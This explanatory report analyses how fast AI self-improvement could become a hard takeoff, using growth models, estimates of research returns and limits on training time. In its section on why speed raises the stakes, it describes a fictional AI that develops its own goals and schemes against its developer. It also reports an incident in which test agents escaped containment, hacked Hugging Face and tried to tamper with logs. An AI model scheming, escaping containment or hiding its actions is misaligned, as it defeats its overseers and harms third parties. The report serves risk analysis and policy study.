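They have revised those dates several times. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was running at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as the scenario had predicted for mid 2026. They also changed their forecasting model to include the time needed to retrain AI systems, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

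In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecast in the opposite direction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers sometime in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. They estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their main new evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit evaluator METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

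The August and November assessments are compatible because they measure different things. In August the forecasters averaged many indicators, while the five-month figure rests on one uncertain estimate for one company. Other measures still lag behind the scenario. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). In that data, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected.

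### Why speed raises the stakes

Engineers learn to make a technology safe partly by watching earlier versions fail. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team starts work on Agent-3 in April and needs months to learn its strengths and weaknesses. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. By September, Agent-4 has replaced it. At September's pace, 25 years' worth of algorithmic progress would occur during a six-month study of a new model. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to recognize a problem, even if they have time to look for it.

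Mistakes could also carry over from one generation to the next, even without any bad intent. When AI produces the training data, writes the tests and monitors the results, a flaw in that AI can affect both its successor and the checks that should catch the flaw. In the scenario, Agent-3 tries to make Agent-4 follow OpenBrain's written rules and fails for much the same reason that the human staff failed with Agent-3. Neither the staff nor Agent-3 can reliably tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so training rewards both. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own and is willing to scheme against the company.

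Agent-4 is fictional, but Chan and colleagues describe a real case of AI agents escaping supervision. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident shows that agents can get past containment, but it is not evidence that they would corrupt a successor, because none of them was building one.

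Competition also becomes more dangerous. In the scenario, China is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. Because OpenBrain has been working at 10 to 25 times the normal pace, those two months equal 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenBrain is now moving at 25 times the normal pace and China at 10 times, so the gap grows by 15 months of ordinary progress every month. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to strike early, and Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might threaten or take preemptive action.

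They see a similar danger within countries. Courts, legislatures and competing companies can restrain a powerful group only while the group can't vastly outthink and outmaneuver them. A few people with secret access to the best AI might gain such an advantage. If AI also ran important parts of the state, this group would need fewer officials' cooperation to seize power.

Defenses can take longer to build than a takeoff lasts. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Existing rules could also stop working. Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that rapid software progress would make such thresholds outdated.

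### What could soften the impact

The physical world would slow some of the consequences. Even superhuman AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments, suppliers of specialized materials and regulators. A cure that AI designed in an afternoon might still need years of trials. These delays would give society more time to adapt to new medicines, weapons and factories, but they would offer little protection from hacking or manipulation, which need only computers and an internet connection.

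AI can help defenders too. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defense could keep pace with each other in computer security, where both are largely digital, although organizations would still take time to install fixes. AI could also speed up safety research. That would help most if people could trust the results, and the problem of using AI reliably to oversee other AI is still unsolved.

Another counterweight is diffusion, the spread of capabilities from the leading company to everyone else. If competitors soon have similar systems, no single company or country can dominate for long. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate that China's best models were about four months behind the leaders. That lag is ordinarily short, but it could span most of a hard takeoff. But diffusion also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities.

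### Measures proposed in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of the risks emerges, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once a takeoff had begun.

Oversight would start with reporting from inside companies. Developers would tell governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI performs, how quickly their algorithms are improving and what incidents their internal systems have caused. They would also report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Auditors might work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

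Voluntary openness has limits. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. Confidential reports to a regulator would largely avoid that problem, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's judgment.

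A stronger measure would limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. This would leave some time to study each system before the next one, but regulators would first have to agree on how to measure capability. Forethought recommends putting strong technical safeguards in place before companies automate their research.

Governments could also prepare to pause AI development. Chan and colleagues suggest working out with data center operators how to halt particular AI research workloads, developing ways to verify that competitors have halted theirs, and practicing with war games. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Lifland and colleagues, after their November forecast, called for an immediate pause or a substantial slowdown. Ideally,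 they would start with an industry-wide pause and follow it with an international agreement.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would delay the benefits of AI and that governments could abuse them, for example by slowing research at every company except a favored one.

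## When does the self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Once AI systems do all of the research, each improvement lets them do more research, but the next improvement also requires more. If their research capacity grows faster than the amount required, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before. If the amount required grows faster, AI keeps getting better, but more and more slowly.

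Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the easy ideas are gone by then, and the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The two researchers need three months for their six papers, and the four who follow need four and a half months for their eighteen, so the loop fades as each doubling takes longer than the last.

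Now suppose the second doubling needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but here each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, while the number of researchers doubles, so the loop speeds up.

### The growth model

Economists use a more general version, which Charles Jones published in 1995 and others have since applied to particular technologies. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as:

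dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, for example how much useful work an AI system does per unit of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is research labour, the effective number of human and AI researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41 percent, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

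The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate. If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find.

Under full automation, the researchers are copies of the AI itself, so E depends on A. Chan and colleagues set E equal to k·A, where k is a constant. This is straightforward if A measures how cheaply AI runs, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If A measures how cheaply a company can train AI, the improvement gives better researchers instead of more of them. The formula then needs the further assumption, which they call potentially questionable, that the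 effective number of researchers rises in proportion. Either way, the growth rate becomes:

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so the loop speeds up when r is above 1. r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort behind it.

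### Diminishing returns are not enough to stop the loop

This condition makes it easier to assess Thorstad's objection that ideas become harder to find. The evidence that they do is strong. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling sharply in all of them. Thorstad's eighteenfold figure for computer chips comes from this paper.

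AI research has used up easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples. Developers removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and nobody can make either discovery again.

All of this shows that β is above zero. The loop would fail to speed up only if β were at least as large as λ, a much stronger claim that the history of chips doesn't support. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both may be somewhat too high.

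Chip progress didn't explode, despite this high r, because the industry had to hire its additional researchers. The hardware figures also count spending on equipment, so they would overstate the returns to adding researchers alone. They show that r can be well above 1 even when returns diminish steeply, but they are no guide to the value of r for AI software.

### One loop that speeds up and one that fades

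Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in an example. Both values are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, and they give an r of about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

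If the pattern continues, the twelfth doubling starts at about month 18 and takes roughly a week. When it ends, software is about 4,000 times as good as at the start.

If β and the length of the first doubling stay the same but λ is only 0.73, then r is about 0.72 and each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the last.

| Doubling | Length if r is 1.39 | Complete by | Length if r is 0.72 | Complete by |
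|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | month 4.5 | 4.5 months | month 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | month 10.5 | 6.6 months | month 17 |
| 6th | just over 1 month | month 15 | 12 months | month 46 |
| 9th | about 2 weeks | month 17 | 21 months | after 8 years |
| 12th | about 1 week | month 18 | 38 months | after 16 years |

The two loops would be hard to tell apart early on. After six months, software is 2.6 times as good in the loop that speeds up and 2.5 times as good in the other. After a year, it is about 13 times as good in the first and 5 times as good in the second. Most of the difference comes later, because the loop that speeds up takes fifteen months for its first six doublings and only three months for the next six.

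Whether r is above 1 determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. How quickly that happens also depends on the length of the first doubling, and Chan and colleagues' choice is cautious. It assumes that a fully automated workforce, which they think could equal millions of researchers, starts out no faster than today's companies. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that software would double every month or two once AI could do all the research. A shorter first doubling would shorten all the times in the example proportionally. If it took one month instead of 4.5, progress would be ten times as fast within about four months.

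A fast start also matters if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Their very rough guess is that better software, better chips and higher spending together now improve the best AI systems by a comparable amount each year. Progress in such a loop slows from the start, so it is not a hard takeoff, but it would begin with AI that could already do all AI research. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

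The 17-month figure also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although λ is supposed to capture the losses from crowding. Tadepalli's version of the model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, reaching that speed takes more than three and a half years. So a loop can be well above the threshold and still be too slow for a hard takeoff, unless it also starts fast.

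### What the evidence says about r

Nobody can observe a fully automated loop yet, but researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the work. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, then E^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. It follows that:

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research labour

Eth and Davidson's crudest estimate of r compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the workforce. For problems with large datasets, the typical family of computer algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they suggest treating with extra caution.

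The averages in the 17-month example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They compared the growth in training efficiency with the growth in research labour, which they approximated by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals reach well below 1.

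Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate concerns the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have. It combines four measures of efficiency. The main one is the fall in the compute models need to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the other three concern training. The measures suggest that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Together, these growth rates put r at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

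| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision, training | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI systems, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Chip density | about 5 | not available | calculated from Bloom and colleagues |

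Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90 percent intervals, and Tadepalli's is a 95 percent interval. Other estimates for software vary just as widely. Eth and Davidson cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is weak evidence that a fully automated loop would speed up. It is weak because most of the ranges for AI include values both above and below 1. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of field, and nobody knows which past field will most resemble research done by AI.

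The value of 1.07 is also so close to 1 that it matters less whether the loop speeds up or fades. If λ is 1, each doubling would take about 96 percent as long as the last. Progress would become ten times as fast only after 51 doublings, which would take more than seven years and make software about two million billion times as good. Progress would almost certainly reach some limit before then.

This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that steady progress would require returns within an extremely narrow band. Progress is perfectly steady only if r is exactly 1, but when λ is 1 and r is between about 0.93 and 1.07, successive doublings differ in length by at most about 5 percent, and progress would look steady for years. All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are clearly above this band, and Tadepalli's is at its edge.

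### Why r could be lower than the estimates

The main concern about these estimates is that companies' stocks of chips grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock would stay roughly fixed. If past software progress depended on the additional chips, the estimates overstate what researchers could have achieved without them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for this. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half of the compute. Together,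 the tested improvements increased efficiency by a factor of less than 10. Even with other improvements from published research included, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that some improvements become more valuable as compute grows. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed about one eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

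The switch to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient, when extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

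As a result, the measured rate of progress depends on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains one modern design with more compute every year and discovers nothing new. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent improvement over the LSTM would stop if the company had a fixed stock of chips.

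These results are a good reason to lower r, but they don't show by how much. A loop with fixed compute would start with the enormous data centers that leading companies already have, rather than at the small scale of these experiments, so a discovery as important as the transformer would have its full benefit. But past discoveries would no longer automatically become more valuable as compute grew. The loop might also make fewer new discoveries. Eth and Davidson point out that each increase in scale may have given researchers easy ideas that nobody had previously had the compute to try.

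The models in these experiments had at most 29 million adjustable weights, and the figures for 2023 come from extending the measured trends to roughly a million times as much compute. Small errors in the trend for LSTMs could change the totals considerably. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data or include gains from reinforcement learning since 2023.

Fixed compute would also matter because researchers need chips for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if additional labour is a poor enough substitute for those chips, the loop speeds up only if ideas become easier to find, even if r is above 1.

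### Why r could be higher

Most estimates of software progress count only improvements in pretraining and leave out post-training and scaffolds, which have contributed a growing share of recent progress. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often had the same effect in a particular area as five times more training compute, and occasionally as a hundred times more. These gains multiply with those from better pretraining, so leaving them out makes software progress look slower than it was.

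The estimates also miss the value of new abilities, such as running an experiment without help, because they measure only how much less compute a model needs for things that earlier models could already do. Eth and Davidson think that new abilities have done more than lower costs to make AI more useful.

They allow for these omissions by raising r by up to a factor of two for post-training and similar improvements, and plausibly by another factor of two for new abilities, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the stock of chips would be fixed. The final range is a sensible statement of uncertainty, but the adjustments behind it are judgments, and each is large enough to move most of the published estimates across the threshold.

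Errors in the count of researchers could bias r in either direction. Transformers, for example, might owe something to people who published in other fields. If the number of those people grew more slowly than the number of language researchers, the estimates overstate the growth in research labour and the true r is higher, while faster growth would mean the true r is lower. Tadepalli's figures have a different problem, because the staff data start in late 2022 but the main efficiency data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

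Better measurements of efficiency progress could narrow the range considerably. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of that progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten. AI companies could probably provide much better ones, since they know how much compute their own models need.

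### What the model leaves out

The standard model treats the quantity of AI as a perfect substitute for its quality. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in his remark about chimpanzees. If a few brilliant researchers are worth more than any number of mediocre ones, improvements in intelligence could speed up the loop more than the model predicts.

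Tadepalli's alternative separates efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to humans eventually limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks. A lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

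The estimate of 1.07 measures the returns on efficiency. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and gets a central value of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise figure.

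This model is more realistic about the period before full automation, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of measuring intelligence. In the model, an AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that one task. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it also can't describe a fully automated loop.

Both models become unreliable when progress is very fast. In the 17-month example, the doublings get so short that software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. In real research, people or machines must solve some problems one after another, and chips can run only so fast. The equation also leaves out generation time, so every improvement takes effect immediately. The first few doublings in the example are therefore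 more credible than the last few.

r can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software, and at that limit r would be zero because further research would achieve nothing. A hard takeoff therefore depends on how much the software can still improve when AI takes over the research.

Like Chalmers, Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human level. They add that training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are reasonable arguments that some room for improvement remains, but they don't show that r would stay high, because returns could decline long before software reached a physical limit.

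An early decline in r would not necessarily make much difference. If r in the 17-month example fell to exactly 1 after five doublings, at about month 14, progress would stop accelerating, but software would still double every five or six weeks. It would complete its twelfth doubling around month 22 or 23, instead of month 18. If r fell well below 1 at the same point, each later doubling would take longer than the one before, and the loop could fade before AI had gone far beyond the human range.

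## Could a generation shrink from months to weeks?

The growth model behind the 17-month example assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, each improved system must first be built, trained and tested, so the speed of the loop also depends on how short a generation can get.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked on an early version of this problem, and Chalmers's four-year illustration builds on his model. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he reasoned that it would halve in two once machines had doubled the effective number of computer scientists. Ord retells the idea more simply in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with AI doing all the work of designing faster computers. Each doubling of computing speed then also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, which halves the wait for the next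 doubling. If the first doubling takes two years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the fifteenth about an hour. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, after which computing speed would be infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. On a graph, it is a vertical asymptote, a line the curve approaches but never reaches.

Solomonoff's own equations also include spending on the machines. If one year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, his model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. He didn't take the infinity literally, because in science it usually means that the equations are breaking down. In the middle case, he forecast growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, which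 would be a soft takeoff.

A singularity doesn't require speed to double every time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modelled computers producing knowledge that in turn improves computers. In his model, a singularity still occurs if total computing power grows only as the square of knowledge. If computing power grows in direct proportion to knowledge, progress is only exponential.

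The same contrast appears in a series of generations. Suppose the first takes two years and the nth works n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 24 months, 6, 2.7, 1.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 3.3 years. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, they take 24 months, 12, 8, 6 and so on. Ten generations then take almost six years, a hundred take just over ten years and a thousand take about 15 years, and the total keeps growing without limit.

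Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that if capability grows at a rate proportional to its own value raised to any power above 1, even slightly, it eventually reaches a singularity, where it becomes infinite. In his equation this takes 10 units of time if the power is 1.1 and 100 if it is 1.01. He also found equations just short of the threshold, where growth is far faster than exponential but capability never becomes infinite. In smooth models like his, this intermediate kind of growth occurs only in a very narrow band of cases, but Ord argues that it is the normal result once a model includes the time each generation takes.

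### Improvement comes in steps

Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed too close to a speaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone before it can get louder again, so the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough. In AI development a step may last months, and then the difference between steps and a smooth curve matters.

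Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If it instead improves only once a year by the same rule, it reaches 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite on every date because it has grown by a finite number of steps, each of finite size.

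The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, even a minimum of one second. Ord's theorem states the exact conditions. If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the capability it adds, a singularity occurs if and only if:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies capability A by 2^A. If the first generation takes a year and capability starts at 1, capability reaches a 620-digit number after 25 months. But there is no singularity, because the total time grows without limit. In another example, the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. This loop reaches a singularity about a hundred years after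 it starts, but after a million generations and more than 13 years, capability is only about 15 times its starting level.

A singularity is therefore a poor test for a hard takeoff, which depends on how fast capability rises across the human range, regardless of what would happen if the process went on forever. The loop without a singularity passes every level that could matter within about two years, while the loop with one is slower than ordinary AI progress for more than a decade.

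A singularity can also mean little because of how capability is measured. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, which it could do without great intelligence. He thinks METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete has the same problem.

### Why doubling times can mislead

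A falling doubling time doesn't show that generations are getting shorter, because larger gains per generation also reduce it.

A hypothetical company releases one new system every year. The first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The average doubling time in those years is 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5. Each generation still takes a year, so the loop can't reach a singularity however large the gains become. The doubling times alone could be mistaken for Solomonoff's pattern, in which the doublings get closer together as a fixed date approaches.

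Growth rates can mislead in the same way. If capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, the standard growth model suggests that it will reach infinity. Ord points out that capability would never become infinite if this pattern continued, though it would still multiply about 310-fold in the first year. He concludes that no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes next.

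The danger to society depends on both how much each generation improves and how long it takes. If each generation took a year and multiplied capability by 256, that would be extremely dangerous, since a single release could carry AI from human level to far beyond it. But people would have a year between releases to study the existing system and decide whether to build the next one. If generations took two weeks, people would have almost no time to do either.

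### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely to limit an intelligence explosion. In the scenario he describes, capability grows exponentially at the familiar pace while people do the research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but faster than when people did the research, until capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

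This course depends on each generation multiplying capability by about the same factor, which Ord considers quite plausible. If each generation only added a fixed amount, then once generations were as short as they could get, growth would be linear.

For an example with numbers, suppose the first generation takes 24 weeks, each later one takes 30 percent less time, and none can take less than two weeks. The times are:

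24, 16.8, 11.8, 8.2, 5.8, 4.0, 2.8, 2, 2, 2 … weeks

The eighth generation is the first to reach the two-week floor, and it ends after about 75 weeks. Without the floor, the generations would keep shrinking and their times would add up to 80 weeks, at which point the loop would reach a singularity. The floor stops the shrinking about five weeks before that.

If each generation makes AI 1.5 times as capable, the first eight multiply capability by about 26. At the two-week floor, there are 26 generations a year, which multiply capability by 1.5²⁶, or about 38,000. By then, the time it takes capability to double has fallen from 41 weeks to less than three and a half.

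Whether this is a hard takeoff depends on when AI reaches human level. On the invented scale used earlier, going from roughly human level to a system that nobody can follow is a 64-fold rise and takes 11 generations. If AI is at human level from the start, the rise takes 81 weeks, which is rather slow for a hard takeoff. If people and AI share the work at first and AI reaches human level after the fourth generation, the rise takes 29 weeks. If the time per generation has already fallen to its floor when AI reaches human level, the rise takes 22 weeks.

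A higher floor makes a large difference:

| Shortest possible generation | Generations per year at the floor | Yearly growth at the floor | Time for a 64-fold rise at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 26 | about 38,000-fold | 22 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 13 | about 195-fold | 44 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 6.5 | about 14-fold | 88 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 4 | about 5-fold | 2 years and 9 months |

A minimum generation time therefore always rules out a singularity, but it rules out a hard takeoff only if it is long relative to the capability gained per generation. With a 13-week minimum, each generation would have to multiply capability by 8 for AI to cross the same range in six months.

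### How long does training have to take?

The 13-week row is close to current practice. Chan and colleagues call training runs the most significant time-consuming process in AI research and report that they can take three months or more. Their figure comes from a July 2025 analysis by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman, who expected the largest runs to stop getting longer by around 2027. The trend until then was towards longer runs, while a hard takeoff would require shorter ones.

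But companies choose to train for three months, and a shorter run is technically possible. Eth and Davidson of Forethought describe the choice as a compromise between the value of finishing early, the price of compute and how quickly that price is expected to change. If progress were so fast that a model became outdated within weeks, companies would have a strong reason to train for less time, even if that made each model somewhat worse.

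More efficient training would reduce that sacrifice. If its algorithms became six times as efficient, about two and a half doublings, a company with a fixed set of chips could train an equally capable model in two weeks instead of 12. It could also divide the gains between speed and quality. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first run takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times as efficient. The company could make its next run a third as long, about 20 days, and still train with ten times as much effective compute.

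In the 24-week example, if training takes up the whole generation, each new run has 30 percent less time on the same chips and still has to produce a system 1.5 times as capable. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, algorithms have to become about 2.1 times as efficient in each generation, instead of 1.5 times, because part of the progress goes to making up for the shorter run. Whether they can improve that fast depends on the returns to research effort, r.

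Davidson estimates this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. His best guess is that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before progress became twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which goes into halving the length of the training run, so acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally much larger if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

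This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over all the research while runs are still long. Software initially doubles about once a month, or roughly ten times as fast as when he wrote. He then calculated how long capability would take to become infinite:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
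|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

For comparison, the 17-month example needs about 2.6 doublings to double the pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months if training runs still take about three months when AI takes over. An explosion that fast becomes much more plausible if runs already take a month or less by then.

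The infinities in this model conflict with Ord's theorem if training has any minimum length. The table is better read as a rough estimate of how soon progress would become fast enough for that minimum, whatever it is, to become the constraint. The model also favors fast progress by assuming that a single system trains continuously while better algorithms arrive. If each new system had to start training from scratch, the delays would probably be longer.

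Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. Ord's theorem shows that this condition is too weak, because runs could keep getting shorter without ever falling below a month. But Eth and Davidson don't expect runs to shrink forever, and a hard takeoff doesn't require it, since a fall from three months to two or three weeks could be enough.

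### Improving a model without starting again

Companies can also avoid some of the wait by improving a model they already have. They can put it through repeated rounds of post-training, which has usually taken far less time than pretraining, or give it a better scaffold. They can also run more copies of it on the same chips, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Davidson's table leaves out these gains, and he thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

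The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of what makes AI better. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades and designing better pretraining takes months, while an agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. But an agent that kept rewriting its scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same.

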